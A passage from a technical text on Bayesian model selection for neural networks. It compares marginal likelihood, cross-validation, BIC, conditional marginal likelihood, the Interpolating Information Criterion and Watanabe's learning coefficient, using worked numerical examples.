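The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A large model can therefore have high evidence despite its many parameters if its prior already favours functions like the true one. Fortuin (2026) argued in a workshop talk on Bayesian model choice that simplicity can in practice be defined only relative to a prior belief or a system of representation.

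### A prior that changes the evidence but not the predictions

The example of 100 draws from a normal distribution, used above for WAIC, had a flat prior over the whole number line. This prior works for WAIC but not for the evidence. It doesn't integrate to one, so the modeller can multiply it by any constant. The constant cancels out of the posterior, but it stays in the evidence and leaves the value of the evidence undefined, as *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (Martino and Llorente, 2026) explains.

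So give the unknown mean a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. The known variance is again 1. Suppose that the sample average $\bar y$ is 1 and the sample variance is 1. The log evidence is then

$$-50\log(2\pi)-\frac{99}{2}-\frac12\log(1+100\tau^2)-\frac{\bar y^2}{2(\tau^2+0.01)}.$$

A prior with $\tau=10$ is already vague, because the data determine the mean to within about 0.1. The table compares this prior with one a hundred times wider, assuming the first draw is 1.

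| | $\tau=10$ | $\tau=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | −146.00 | −150.60 |
| of which the first prediction | −3.23 | −7.83 |
| of which the other 99 predictions | −142.77 | −142.78 |
| Centre of the final predictive distribution | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| Its standard deviation | 1.005 | 1.005 |

Widening the prior lowers the log evidence by 4.60, almost exactly $\log 100$, so the Bayes factor is about 100 to 1 in favour of the narrower prior. Yet after training, the two models make practically the same predictions, and both have a WAIC of 1.424. Nearly all of the difference in log evidence comes from the first prediction, when the model with the wider prior spread its probability over values in the thousands.

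A good model can have a lower marginal likelihood than a worse one if its prior is wide enough. Martino and Llorente show this for a uniform prior over a region of the parameter space. As the region grows, the posterior converges to a fixed shape, but the marginal likelihood shrinks towards zero. A prior that carries almost no information about the parameters therefore strongly affects model comparison.

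### Cross-validation with every size of held-out set

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, give an exact account of where the sensitivity comes from. Let $S_p$ be the score from leave-$p$-out cross-validation: hold out $p$ examples, fit the model to the other $n-p$, take the average log predictive density of the held-out examples, and average again over every possible choice of the $p$ examples. They prove that

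$$\log p(D)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S_p.$$

The proof averages the chain-rule sum over all orders of the examples. This leaves the sum unchanged because a model that treats the examples as interchangeable assigns them the same total probability in any order. In a random order, the example in position $i$ is a random example predicted from a random set of $i-1$ others, so its average score is $S_p$ with $p=n-i+1$.

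The log evidence is thus $n$ times the average cross-validation score over every size of held-out set, from $S_1$, which is leave-one-out cross-validation, to $S_n$, which uses no training data and scores only the prior. Fong and Holmes also prove that the log predictive density is the only scoring rule, up to a scale factor, for which the running total doesn't depend on the order of the data.

The first tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. For the tumour network, which has 302,436 training patches, these terms would describe models trained on about 15,000 patches on average, but the developer intends to deploy one trained on all of them. Early terms carry the same weight as late ones, so they lower the marginal likelihood of a model that learns slowly at first but eventually predicts better than the alternatives.

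One argument for including some of these terms is that complex models tend to overfit small training sets, so holding out more data penalizes complexity more strongly. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result that leave-one-out cross-validation can fail to find the true linear model even with unlimited data, and that the held-out share must approach 100% for cross-validation to succeed. But a model can predict well without having the true form. For example, a model with an unnecessary coefficient close to zero predicts almost perfectly.

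Their own example shows that the earliest terms can change which model ranks first. They generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. When the prior on the slope had a standard deviation of 1, the log evidence was −156.26 for the line and −158.82 for the constant. With a standard deviation of 100, the line's log evidence fell to −160.81, below the constant's. The quadratic has two coefficients with this prior, and its log evidence fell by 9.1, twice as much as the line's.

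Their remedy is to train on part of the data first and start scoring only after that. With half the data used for this initial training and the scores rescaled to 100 points, the line scored −149.66 under the first prior and −149.68 under the second, and the constant scored −153.21 under both.

### The Laplace approximation and BIC

For the normal mean, the integral has an exact formula. For a neural network it doesn't, and sampling from the prior is hopeless, because practically no random setting of the weights fits the training labels. Most work on neural networks therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. For $k$ parameters,

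$$\log p(D)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat\theta)+\log p(\hat\theta)+\frac k2\log(2\pi)-\frac12\log\det A.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the peak that training finds, and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)]$ at $\hat\theta$. When the peak is sharp, $A$ has a large determinant and the posterior is narrow, so the last three terms together are the Occam factor for a model with many parameters.

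When the data determine every parameter, $A$ grows in proportion to $n$, and $\log\det A$ is about $k\log n$ plus a constant. Dropping every term that doesn't grow with $n$ gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978:

$$\log p(D\mid\hat\theta)-\frac k2\log n,$$

with $\hat\theta$ now the maximum-likelihood estimate. (Many texts multiply this by −2.) BIC ignores the prior completely. In the example with the normal mean it is −143.70 for both priors. On the same scale AIC subtracts 1 per parameter, so BIC has the larger penalty from eight examples upwards.

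BIC gives absurd results for large networks. On the tumour network's training set, it subtracts 6.3 per parameter, or 6.3 million for a network with a million parameters. Giving every patch a 50% chance of being a tumour would score about −210,000, so BIC would rank even a perfectly fitting network of that size far below guessing. The formula applies the full penalty to directions in which the loss is flat, although the data have not narrowed those parameters at all. Statisticians have developed replacements for singular and overparameterized models.

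The Laplace approximation handles a flat direction better, since the posterior there is as wide as the prior, but it describes only one peak. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution whose mean is $\sin w$, with a uniform prior on $w$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Because the sine repeats, a wider prior contains proportionally more good values of $w$, so the true evidence stays roughly constant as $\alpha$ grows. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak and divides by the prior's width. Neural networks also have many equivalent peaks, for instance because their hidden units can be reordered without changing the output.

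### The case for using it in deep learning

The attraction for a developer is that the evidence requires no held-out data. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the Laplace approximation cheap enough for image classifiers. They approximate the matrix $A$ from first derivatives of the network's outputs or its log-likelihood, and then either treat each layer separately or keep only the diagonal. Their method alternates between two steps:

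1. Train the weights in the usual way for several passes through the data.
2. Estimate the log evidence at the current weights and adjust the prior by gradient ascent to raise it.

The main adjustable part of the prior is its precision, the inverse of its variance, which has a separate value for each layer. High precision keeps the weights close to zero, as weight decay does in ordinary training. After training, the developer picks the architecture with the highest final evidence.

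Immer and colleagues ranked about 40 networks of different widths and depths on each of three sets of small images. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 kinds of object. It was 69% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They attribute the lower figure to cases where a much smaller network had higher evidence than a slightly more accurate one.

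Tuning the prior this way also improved the networks. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% when the prior precision was chosen by cross-validation. Training took about twice as long as a single ordinary run, which is only enough time to test two settings with cross-validation.

### Training speed as a proxy

The chain-rule sum suggests an estimate that takes even less computation. If each term is the loss on an example the model hasn't yet seen, the negative log evidence is the area under a learning curve, which tends to be small for a model that learns from few examples. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* that for linear models trained by gradient descent on growing subsets of the data, a sum of losses gives a lower bound on the log evidence. The argument extends to infinitely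 wide networks.

For ordinary networks, they conjectured that the sum of the losses over training would play a similar role. In a test on FashionMNIST, architectures with a lower sum had a lower test loss. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in follow-up work, Ru and colleagues found that the summed losses ranked candidate architectures better than several other measures, including validation accuracy early in training.

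However, a model that trains faster does not always have higher evidence, because the area depends on where the curve starts as well as how quickly it falls. In the worked example, the model with $\tau=1000$ starts 4.6 nats behind the other model and almost catches up in one step, so it improves faster but still has lower evidence. Lotfi and colleagues constructed a similar counterexample, in which the faster learner also had a lower marginal likelihood.

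### The case against

Lotfi and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood is a good way to compare fixed hypotheses, such as theories of Mercury's orbit. They object to using it to choose among trained models, because it measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while the developer wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) makes the same point and adds that a higher marginal likelihood need not mean better predictions, even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

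They demonstrate the difference on curves made of sine and cosine waves. The true curve had waves up to order 9, with smaller coefficients for the higher orders, and the data were 100 noisy observations of it. Of the two models compared, only the one with waves up to order 9 could represent the true curve, because the other stopped at order 3. Both had standard normal priors on every coefficient, which were too wide for the higher orders. The log evidence was higher for the order-3 model (53.8) than for the order-9 model (28.9), although the order-9 model fitted the true curve much better.

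The learning curves explain the result. The order-3 model predicted better until there were about 50 points, after which the order-9 model did. But the order-9 model's early deficit was so large that its evidence stayed lower until there were 297 points. Between about 50 and 296 points, choosing by evidence would therefore have meant choosing the worse predictor. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that matched the true sizes of the coefficients, it did well with both few points and many.

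They then tested 25 convolutional and residual neural networks, using a set-up modelled on that of Immer and colleagues. (Residual networks add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.) This time they first held the prior precision fixed. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at a precision of 100. The correlation became negative at lower precisions, and was most negative at 0.001, the lowest precision they tried. Changing the precision had little effect on the networks' accuracy, but it changed how the evidence ranked the architectures.

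The Occam factor accounts for much of this. Lowering the prior precision from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior about 316 times wider, which reduces the log marginal likelihood by up to 5.8 nats for every parameter that the data determine. Large networks have the most such parameters, so they are penalized most, even though they tend to be more accurate on these datasets.

These results don't contradict the 97% correlation, because Immer and colleagues tuned the prior precision of every layer. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the correlation became positive again. When they tuned a single precision for the whole network, it was positive over all the architectures but negative among the plain convolutional ones. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that there is no general recipe for how many settings of the prior to tune. Without one, a developer needs held-out labels to check whether the marginal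 likelihood ranks models correctly, and could use those labels to rank the models directly.

Tuning more of the prior can lead to overfitting. In the extreme, a modeller could choose a prior concentrated on one setting that fits the training data perfectly. The Occam factor would then be close to 1 and the evidence very high, even though the model had only memorized the data. Lotfi and colleagues showed a milder case with a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions. They used a small neural network as the prior's mean function and trained it to maximize the evidence. The resulting model fit the training points closely but made poor, overconfident predictions outside the range of the training inputs.

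Arbel and colleagues are more favourable to the marginal likelihood and consider it a reasonable approach to model selection, though they judge the debate "far from concluded". They point out that PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound a model's expected loss using its training loss and the distance between posterior and prior, give a guarantee for models with high marginal likelihood, provided that the modeller has computed the posterior correctly. That condition is hard to meet for large networks. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't make the marginal likelihood a good way to select models. A bound limits how bad the loss can be, and the model with the best bound may not have the lowest loss.

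### The conditional marginal likelihood

If the early terms cause the trouble, the modeller can leave them out. The conditional log marginal likelihood starts the sum at example $m$:

$$\log p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m})=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i}).$$

The log conditional marginal likelihood is the log probability of the later data after the model has updated on the earlier data. Averaged over random orders of the data, it equals the score that Fong and Holmes compute after preparatory training. It is easier to estimate than the full marginal likelihood because draws from the posterior after $m-1$ examples fit the remaining data fairly well, unlike draws from the prior.

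On the wave data, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 points and averaged over 200 orderings of the data. The conditional score was 11.45 for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the correct order-9 model, which reverses the ranking by evidence. The 28.9 may be a misprint, because it is the same as the order-9 model's full evidence, and with noise of the stated size the log densities of the 15 remaining points can add up to at most about 21. The reversal is still plausible, because the learning curves also show the order-9 model ahead after 85 points.

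Across the 25 architectures, the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but so overconfident that their few mistakes greatly reduced their log density. The correlation improved after Lotfi and colleagues recalibrated the networks' confidence.

### Kirsch's critique and the ordinary validation loss

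A developer who fits a model to one part of the data and scores it on the rest seems to be doing ordinary validation. The two procedures differ in how they combine the held-out examples. With $S$ draws from the posterior given the earlier data, the conditional marginal likelihood is approximately

$$\log\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\ \prod_{i\ge m}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta^s),$$

while the total validation score of the averaged prediction is

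$$\sum_{i\ge m}\log\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta^s).$$

The first is a joint score, which multiplies the examples' probabilities within each draw and then averages over the draws. The second averages over the draws separately for each example.

Suppose there are two held-out examples and two draws. If one draw gives both correct labels a probability of 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1, the averaged prediction for each example is 0.5 and the validation score is −1.39. The joint probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41, so the conditional score is −0.89. If instead one draw gives the two correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the validation score is still −1.39, but the joint probability falls to 0.09 and the conditional score to −2.41.

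The joint score is higher in the first case because the first label is evidence of which draw to trust for the second. The joint score therefore includes what the model would gain by continuing to learn from the held-out labels. A classifier whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't get this gain, so the validation loss is a closer match for it. The two scores are identical for a single trained network because there is only one draw.

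Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, bases a critique on this distinction between joint scores and scores for individual points. The conditional marginal likelihood depends on the order of the data unless the modeller averages over orders, as Lotfi and colleagues do in an appendix. Even then, only its last term equals leave-one-out cross-validation. The earlier terms score models trained on less data, so the sum is the area under the later part of the learning curve rather than its height at the end.

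With enough data, the two kinds of score agree once each is expressed per example, but Kirsch notes that this can take a lot of data. Until then they can disagree, and the disagreement is worst when the model with the better-matched prior has the less accurate form. That model predicts better early on and worse in the long run, as the order-3 model did on the wave data. Kirsch gives a simple binary regression task in which both the conditional marginal likelihood and measures of training speed can favour the model that generalizes worse. Discarding more of the early terms reduces the problem, but also brings the score closer to ordinary cross-validation. In a later blog post, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"* (2024), Kirsch also questions how applicable and effective the conditional version is in deep learning.

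The results of Lotfi and colleagues show only a modest advantage for the conditional marginal likelihood over validation in choosing an architecture. The validation score of predictions averaged over multiple sets of weights also tracked test accuracy, but the score of a single set of trained weights did not, possibly because single networks are more overconfident. Lotfi and colleagues see a stronger case for using the conditional version to tune thousands of settings at once with gradients, where repeated cross-validation would be impractical.

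### The same scores under distribution shift

All the comparisons with test accuracy or test loss described here used new data from the training distribution. Lyle and colleagues say that their setting does not include out-of-distribution inputs. The PAC-Bayes guarantee likewise concerns new data from that distribution. In the normal-mean example, the log evidence, like WAIC, stays the same when the deployment mean changes.

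Immer and colleagues suggest that the marginal likelihood could be useful in changing environments, where validation data may be unavailable, and in applications whose deployment conditions are largely unknown. In their out-of-distribution detection experiment, using the marginal likelihood to tune the prior made a network trained on CIFAR-10 better at telling CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. The experiment doesn't show whether a higher marginal likelihood goes with higher accuracy on shifted images. Direct tests of that are hard to find, and whether favoring simpler models also works for new inputs depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the training data.

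The conditional version can include some information about distribution shift if the developer has labelled data from several sources. The developer could put data from two hospitals first and a third last, so that the score measures how well a model trained at the first two predicts at the third. The order then matters a great deal, and scoring the third hospital's images jointly would let the model adapt to the early ones before predicting the later ones. A network deployed at a new hospital with fixed weights can't adapt this way, so the developer should score each of the third hospital's images separately, which is ordinary validation on a held-out hospital.

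## Criteria built for overparameterized models

AIC and BIC penalize every parameter equally, which stops making sense when a model has more parameters than training examples and fits every example exactly. Newer criteria measure complexity in other ways, such as by how far the fitted weights lie from the prior's peak or how much of the parameter space gives a low loss.

### Double descent

In *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023) generated 200 training examples from a noisy linear function of 400 inputs. They fitted random feature models, which are two-layer networks that keep their random initial weights in the first layer and train only the output weights. Test error peaked when the number of output weights equaled the number of examples. With more weights, it fell again, to below its level in the smaller models. Mikhail Belkin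 and colleagues described this pattern, known as double descent, in 2019.

With 200 weights and 200 examples, usually only one setting of the weights fits every example, and those weights may have to be large to reproduce the noise. With 2,000 weights, infinitely many settings fit, and training tends to find one with small weights. In the experiment, the size of the learned weights fell as the models grew past 200 weights.

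AIC and BIC rank overparameterized models the wrong way round. If the noise variance is fixed, all models that fit the data exactly have the same training loss. Going from 200 to 2,000 weights then raises the AIC penalty from 1 to 10 nats per example and the BIC penalty from 2.6 to 26. Both criteria therefore select the smallest of these models, which has the highest test error. If the modeller estimates the noise variance from the residuals instead, the fit term contains the logarithm of zero, and every model that fits exactly scores minus infinity.

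Always choosing the largest model isn't a safe alternative. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) note in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* that the test error of regression on polynomial features doesn't always fall a second time as the model grows. A useful criterion has to distinguish models that improve with size from those that don't.

### The Interpolating Information Criterion

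Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, approximate the marginal likelihood of models that fit their data exactly. Suppose the model has $k$ parameters and one numerical output for each of the $n$ training examples, with $k>n$. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Collect the model's predictions on the training inputs in a vector $z$. A whole surface of parameter settings gives the same $z$.
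2. Draw parameters from the prior and compute $z$ each time. This turns the prior on $k$ parameters into a prior on $n$ predictions.
3. Treat $z$ as the parameters of a new model, the dual. The likelihood depends on the original parameters only through $z$, so both models have the same marginal likelihood.
4. Let the assumed noise in the outputs shrink to zero. Only $z=y$ then has any likelihood, so the marginal likelihood becomes the density that the dual's prior gives to the observed outputs $y$.
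5. This density is an integral over the surface of parameter settings that fit the data exactly. Approximate it with the Laplace approximation around $\theta^*$, the setting on that surface with the highest prior density.
6. Choose the width of the prior that maximizes the result, and convert it to a score per example.

The second step requires a correction for how strongly the model stretches or compresses parameter space when it turns parameters into predictions. That correction is the source of the determinant in the final formula:

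$$\text{IIC}=\log\log\frac{p(\theta_0)}{p(\theta^*)}+\frac1n\log\det J+\frac1n\log\mathcal K-\log n.$$

Lower values are better. The first term, in which $\theta_0$ is the overall peak of the prior, penalizes a prior that gives low density to every setting that fits the data. For a normal prior centred on zero, this term equals $2\log\|\theta^*\|$ minus a constant, where $\|\theta^*\|$ is the length of the weight vector. The double logarithm comes from the sixth step, because the best squared width is proportional to $\log[p(\theta_0)/p(\theta^*)]$ and the marginal likelihood contains the logarithm of that width.

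The second term penalizes sharpness. $J$ is an $n\times n$ matrix calculated from the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters, and its determinant is large when small changes to the parameters can change the predictions a lot. Up to a constant factor, $J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta^*$. The Hessian also has at least $k-n$ zero eigenvalues, so its determinant is zero and can't be used to measure sharpness.

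The third term, $\mathcal K$, compares how quickly the prior falls off along the surface of exact fits with how quickly it falls off around its own peak. This term is zero in linear regression with a normal prior. The last term is the same for all models trained on the same data. None of the terms penalizes the number of parameters.

For linear regression with a normal prior, the formula is exact up to constants:

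$$\text{IIC}=2\log\|\theta^*\|+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the features of one training example. Take two examples whose feature vectors have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8, so that the model treats the two inputs as similar. If both outputs are 1, the IIC is −1.10. If the outputs are 1 and −1, it is +1.10, because the weights must be three times as large to tell such similar inputs apart. These values are the same whether the model has three features or three million.

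The criterion requires each training example to constrain the parameters independently, which rules out duplicate inputs. Its derivation doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, though Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest replacing it with a squared-error score. The number of entries in the matrix $J$ grows with the square of the training set's size. For the tumour network, with one output per patch, $J$ would have about 91 billion entries.

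Hodgkinson and colleagues tested linear regression on random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. They averaged their results over 100 draws of 1,000 handwritten-digit images from MNIST. They used BIC for models with fewer features than examples and the IIC for models with more. The combined curve had the double-descent shape except near the threshold. This is a modest test because it compares only different sizes of one kind of linear model and includes no neural network architectures.

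### Regularization against sharpness

Hu and Hodgkinson examine the linear formula as a trade-off between its first two terms. Larger features allow smaller weights, which lowers the first term, but they also make predictions more sensitive to the weights, which raises the second. If every feature grows by the same factor, the two changes cancel, so the score doesn't depend on the features' units. Adding random Fourier features also lowers the first term and raises the second, but by different amounts, and the total falls.

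The formula extends to other penalties on the weights. For penalties on the $q$-th power of each weight, with $q$ above 2, the criterion exists only up to a certain number of features, which is three times the number of examples when $q = 3$. With a penalty on absolute values, as in LASSO, most weights are exactly zero, and both terms can fall as the model grows.

The main test of the IIC used random Fourier features on eight datasets, seven of them collections of small images. For each dataset, it compared the IIC with test error as the number of features varied. On six of the image collections, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.996 for all three penalties tested. On a dataset of face and mouth temperatures, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.85, with wide confidence intervals for two of the penalties.

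The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because only the size of the model varied. On most of the datasets, both the IIC and the test error probably fell steadily as size increased, so ranking the models from largest to smallest would have given the same order. The temperature data are more informative, because when Hu and Hodgkinson used polynomial features, which predicted poorly, the IIC stopped falling steadily with size and followed the test error instead.

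### Gibbs-based AIC and BIC

Chen and colleagues keep the aims of AIC and BIC but derive the penalties for a different training method, the Gibbs algorithm. It draws weights at random with probability proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{-nL_n(\theta)}$, where $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $L_n(\theta)$ is the average training loss, instead of looking for the best-fitting weights. With log loss, this distribution is the posterior. In practice, they sample from it by adding random noise to gradient descent.

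For weights $\hat\theta$ drawn this way, the new version of AIC is

$$\text{AIC}^+=L_n(\hat\theta)+\frac{I}{n}.$$

$I$ is the symmetrized KL information, a measure of how strongly the weights depend on the particular training set. An earlier theorem shows that $I/n$ exactly equals the average gap between training loss and expected loss on new data from the same distribution, for any number of parameters. But $I$ is an average over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, so it can't be computed from just one. Chen and colleagues note that the gap can be estimated from validation data in practice, but a developer who does this is making an ordinary held-out estimate.

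The new version of BIC is

$$\text{BIC}^+=L_n(\hat\theta)+\frac1n\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

$\text{BIC}^+$ averaged over draws from the posterior equals the negative log marginal likelihood per example, without the approximations behind ordinary BIC. A variant, $\text{BIC}^-$, starts from the average loss under the prior and subtracts a divergence in the opposite direction. As $n$ grows with the number of parameters fixed, the penalties of $\text{AIC}^+$ and $\text{BIC}^+$ approach those of ordinary AIC and BIC.

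The divergence is hard to calculate for a general network. For random feature models, the posterior is normal. Chen and colleagues use results about large random matrices to derive a formula for the divergence in these models, based on the ratio of weights to examples, the width of the prior and the size of the learned weights.

In the experiment with 200 examples, classical BIC selected a model of moderate size, while both new versions correctly gave large ones better scores. But neither had a peak at 200 weights, where the test error was worst. Changing the prior's width also affected the $\text{BIC}^+$ penalty differently from the actual gap between training and test loss. Lotfi and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in deep networks, and calculating the marginal likelihood more accurately doesn't remove it.

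### The learning coefficient

The IIC assumes that the parameter settings with zero loss form a smooth surface. In singular models, the set of best settings can have crossings and corners. Watanabe's learning coefficient $\lambda$ covers these cases too. Let $V(c)$ be the share of parameter space, weighted by the prior, where the expected loss is within $c$ of its minimum. As $c$ shrinks towards zero,

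$$V(c)\propto c^{\lambda},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with $k$ parameters, the low-loss region is a $k$-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt c$. Its volume is proportional to $c^{k/2}$, so $\lambda=k/2$.

Two models each have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The first predicts $ax_1+bx_2$ from two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The second is a tiny linear network that predicts $abx$ from one such input. The correct output is always zero, so the expected squared error is $a^2+b^2$ for the first model and $a^2b^2$ for the second.

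| Share of parameter settings with error at most $c$ | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regular model, $a^2+b^2\le c$ | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| Tiny network, $a^2b^2\le c$ | 33% | 5.6% |

Making the tolerance $c$ 100 times smaller shrinks the regular model's share by a factor of 100, but the network's by a factor of about 6. As $c$ gets smaller, the network's factor for each hundredfold reduction approaches 10, the square root of 100. The coefficient is therefore 1 for the regular model and ½ for the network, although both have two parameters. The network's low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, because the prediction is zero whenever either weight is zero.

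Common statistical models behave similarly. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, cite a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance, fitted to data from a single normal distribution. The mixture has three parameters, but its coefficient is 3/4 instead of 3/2. In a mixture of Poisson distributions, each unneeded component adds two parameters but only 1/4 to the coefficient. The coefficient therefore depends on the data as well as the model. If the data come from two distinct Poisson distributions, the two-component mixture needs both components, and its coefficient is 3/2, half its parameter count.

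For neural networks, the local learning coefficient can be far smaller than half the parameter count. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the coefficient. For a network with one input, one output, $H$ hidden tanh units and no biases, fitted to a function that is always zero, twice the coefficient is at most the number of terms of $1+3+5+\dots$ that fit within $H$. With 100 hidden units, ten terms fit, since $1+3+\dots+19=100$. The coefficient is therefore at most 5, while half the parameter count is 100. For networks with one input, the bound matches exact values from earlier work.

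### Free energy and WBIC

Watanabe proved that the learning coefficient takes the place of half the parameter count in the formula for the marginal likelihood. The negative log marginal likelihood, also known as the free energy, is

$$-\log p(D)=nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n+O_p(\log\log n),$$

where $\theta_0$ now stands for the best parameter setting. With $\lambda=k/2$ this is essentially BIC. For the normal mixture with 1,000 examples, the complexity penalty is 5.2 nats, compared with 10.4 from BIC. The same coefficient appears in the prediction error. The expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data from the same distribution exceeds the best possible loss by about $\lambda/n$.

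A modeller usually can't use this formula directly, because $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true distribution. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids the problem. The modeller raises the likelihood to the power $\beta=1/\log n$, which makes the posterior wider, and averages the total training loss over draws from it:

$$\text{WBIC}=\mathbb E_{\beta}\big[nL_n(\theta)\big].$$

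When the likelihood in the posterior is raised to the power $\beta$, the total training loss exceeds its value at $\theta_0$ by about $\lambda/\beta$ on average. Setting $\beta=1/\log n$ makes this excess about $\lambda\log n$, which is the penalty in the free-energy formula. The modeller can therefore estimate the free energy from one sampling run without knowing $\lambda$.

WBIC has an error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which can hide differences between priors. In the earlier example of 100 draws from a normal distribution, WBIC and BIC are both about 143.7 under either prior, while the exact free energy is 146.0 for the narrower prior and 150.6 for the wider one. Chen and colleagues also found that WBIC did not track the marginal likelihood of their random feature models when the prior was very wide.

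WAIC and WBIC need draws from different posteriors, so calculating both normally takes two sampling runs. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derived a relation between their averages over datasets:

$$n\,\mathbb E[\text{WAIC}]=\mathbb E[\text{WBIC}]-\lambda(\log n-1)+\nu+o(1).$$

Here $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation at power $1/\log n$. It equals $\beta/2$ times the expected value of $V$, the sum of posterior variances in WAIC, calculated from the wider posterior. In the normal example, $\lambda$ is ½ and $\nu$ is about ½, so the right-hand side is $143.7-1.8+0.5=142.4$, which matches 100 times the WAIC of 1.424.

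Hayashi and colleagues also estimate $\lambda$ from the variance of the training loss under the wider posterior, so a single sampling run gives both criteria. But the theorem only bounds this shortcut's error in the total score to order $\sqrt{\log n}$, while WAIC's correction to the total training loss, $V$, stays roughly constant as $n$ grows. In large samples, an error within the bound can therefore exceed the correction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shortcut ranks similar models correctly.

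### Estimating the coefficient near a trained solution

A trained network sits at one point in parameter space, and the global coefficient may describe a region that training never reached. The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the volume around a single solution. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate it for deep networks. Muta and Imaizumi describe the estimator in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026):

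1. Start at the trained weights $\theta^*$.
2. Take many small steps, each combining a move downhill in the loss, random noise and a pull that keeps the weights near the start.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Calculate

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\text{average loss}-L_n(\theta^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

If the solution lies in a broad, flat region, the weights can move far without increasing the loss much, so the estimate is low. Muta and Imaizumi used 1,024 inputs and 2,500 steps, and discarded the first 750 steps. With 1,024 inputs, $n\beta$ is about 148, so an average increase in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 3, the coefficient of a regular model with six parameters.

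The method doesn't require a Hessian, but the sampling takes many passes through the data in a large network. According to Kurumadani, researchers have used the method to identify stages in the training of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and to study how attention heads specialize. These results don't show whether the coefficient predicts accuracy on new inputs.

Such estimates become more accurate only slowly with more data. Takio and Suzuki compare three estimators of the global coefficient based on WBIC, all with errors of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million reduces an error of this order by only about 30%. Their own estimator subtracts $n$ times WAIC's training loss term from WBIC and divides the result by $\log n$. In simulations, it had lower bias and variance than the other two, but the models tested were a normal distribution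 and a small Poisson mixture.

### What theory says about generalization

The proof that the excess loss is about $\lambda/n$ covers predictions averaged over the posterior, but developers usually deploy a single set of weights. Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound for that case. If the weights lie within a distance $\delta$ of a setting with the lowest possible expected loss, then with high probability

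$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda LB}{n}}+C\delta^2+\eta.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient at the best setting, $L$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the model and the data, $B$ is the largest possible loss near that setting, and $\eta$ is a margin the user chooses. A larger margin makes the bound more likely to hold.

The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. If $\lambda=5$ and $L=B=1$, the square-root term is 0.55 for a training set the size of the tumour network's, and bringing it below 0.1 would take about 9.2 million examples. The term $C\delta^2$ shrinks with more data only if the trained weights also move closer to the best setting.

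Muta and Imaizumi also prove that twice the local coefficient $\lambda$ is at least the rank of the Hessian of the expected loss (the number of directions in which the loss curves upward). The proof of their generalization bound uses this result to replace the rank with $2\lambda$, so the rank itself would give a bound at least as tight. The coefficient is more practical because the near-zero eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian make its rank hard to determine numerically.

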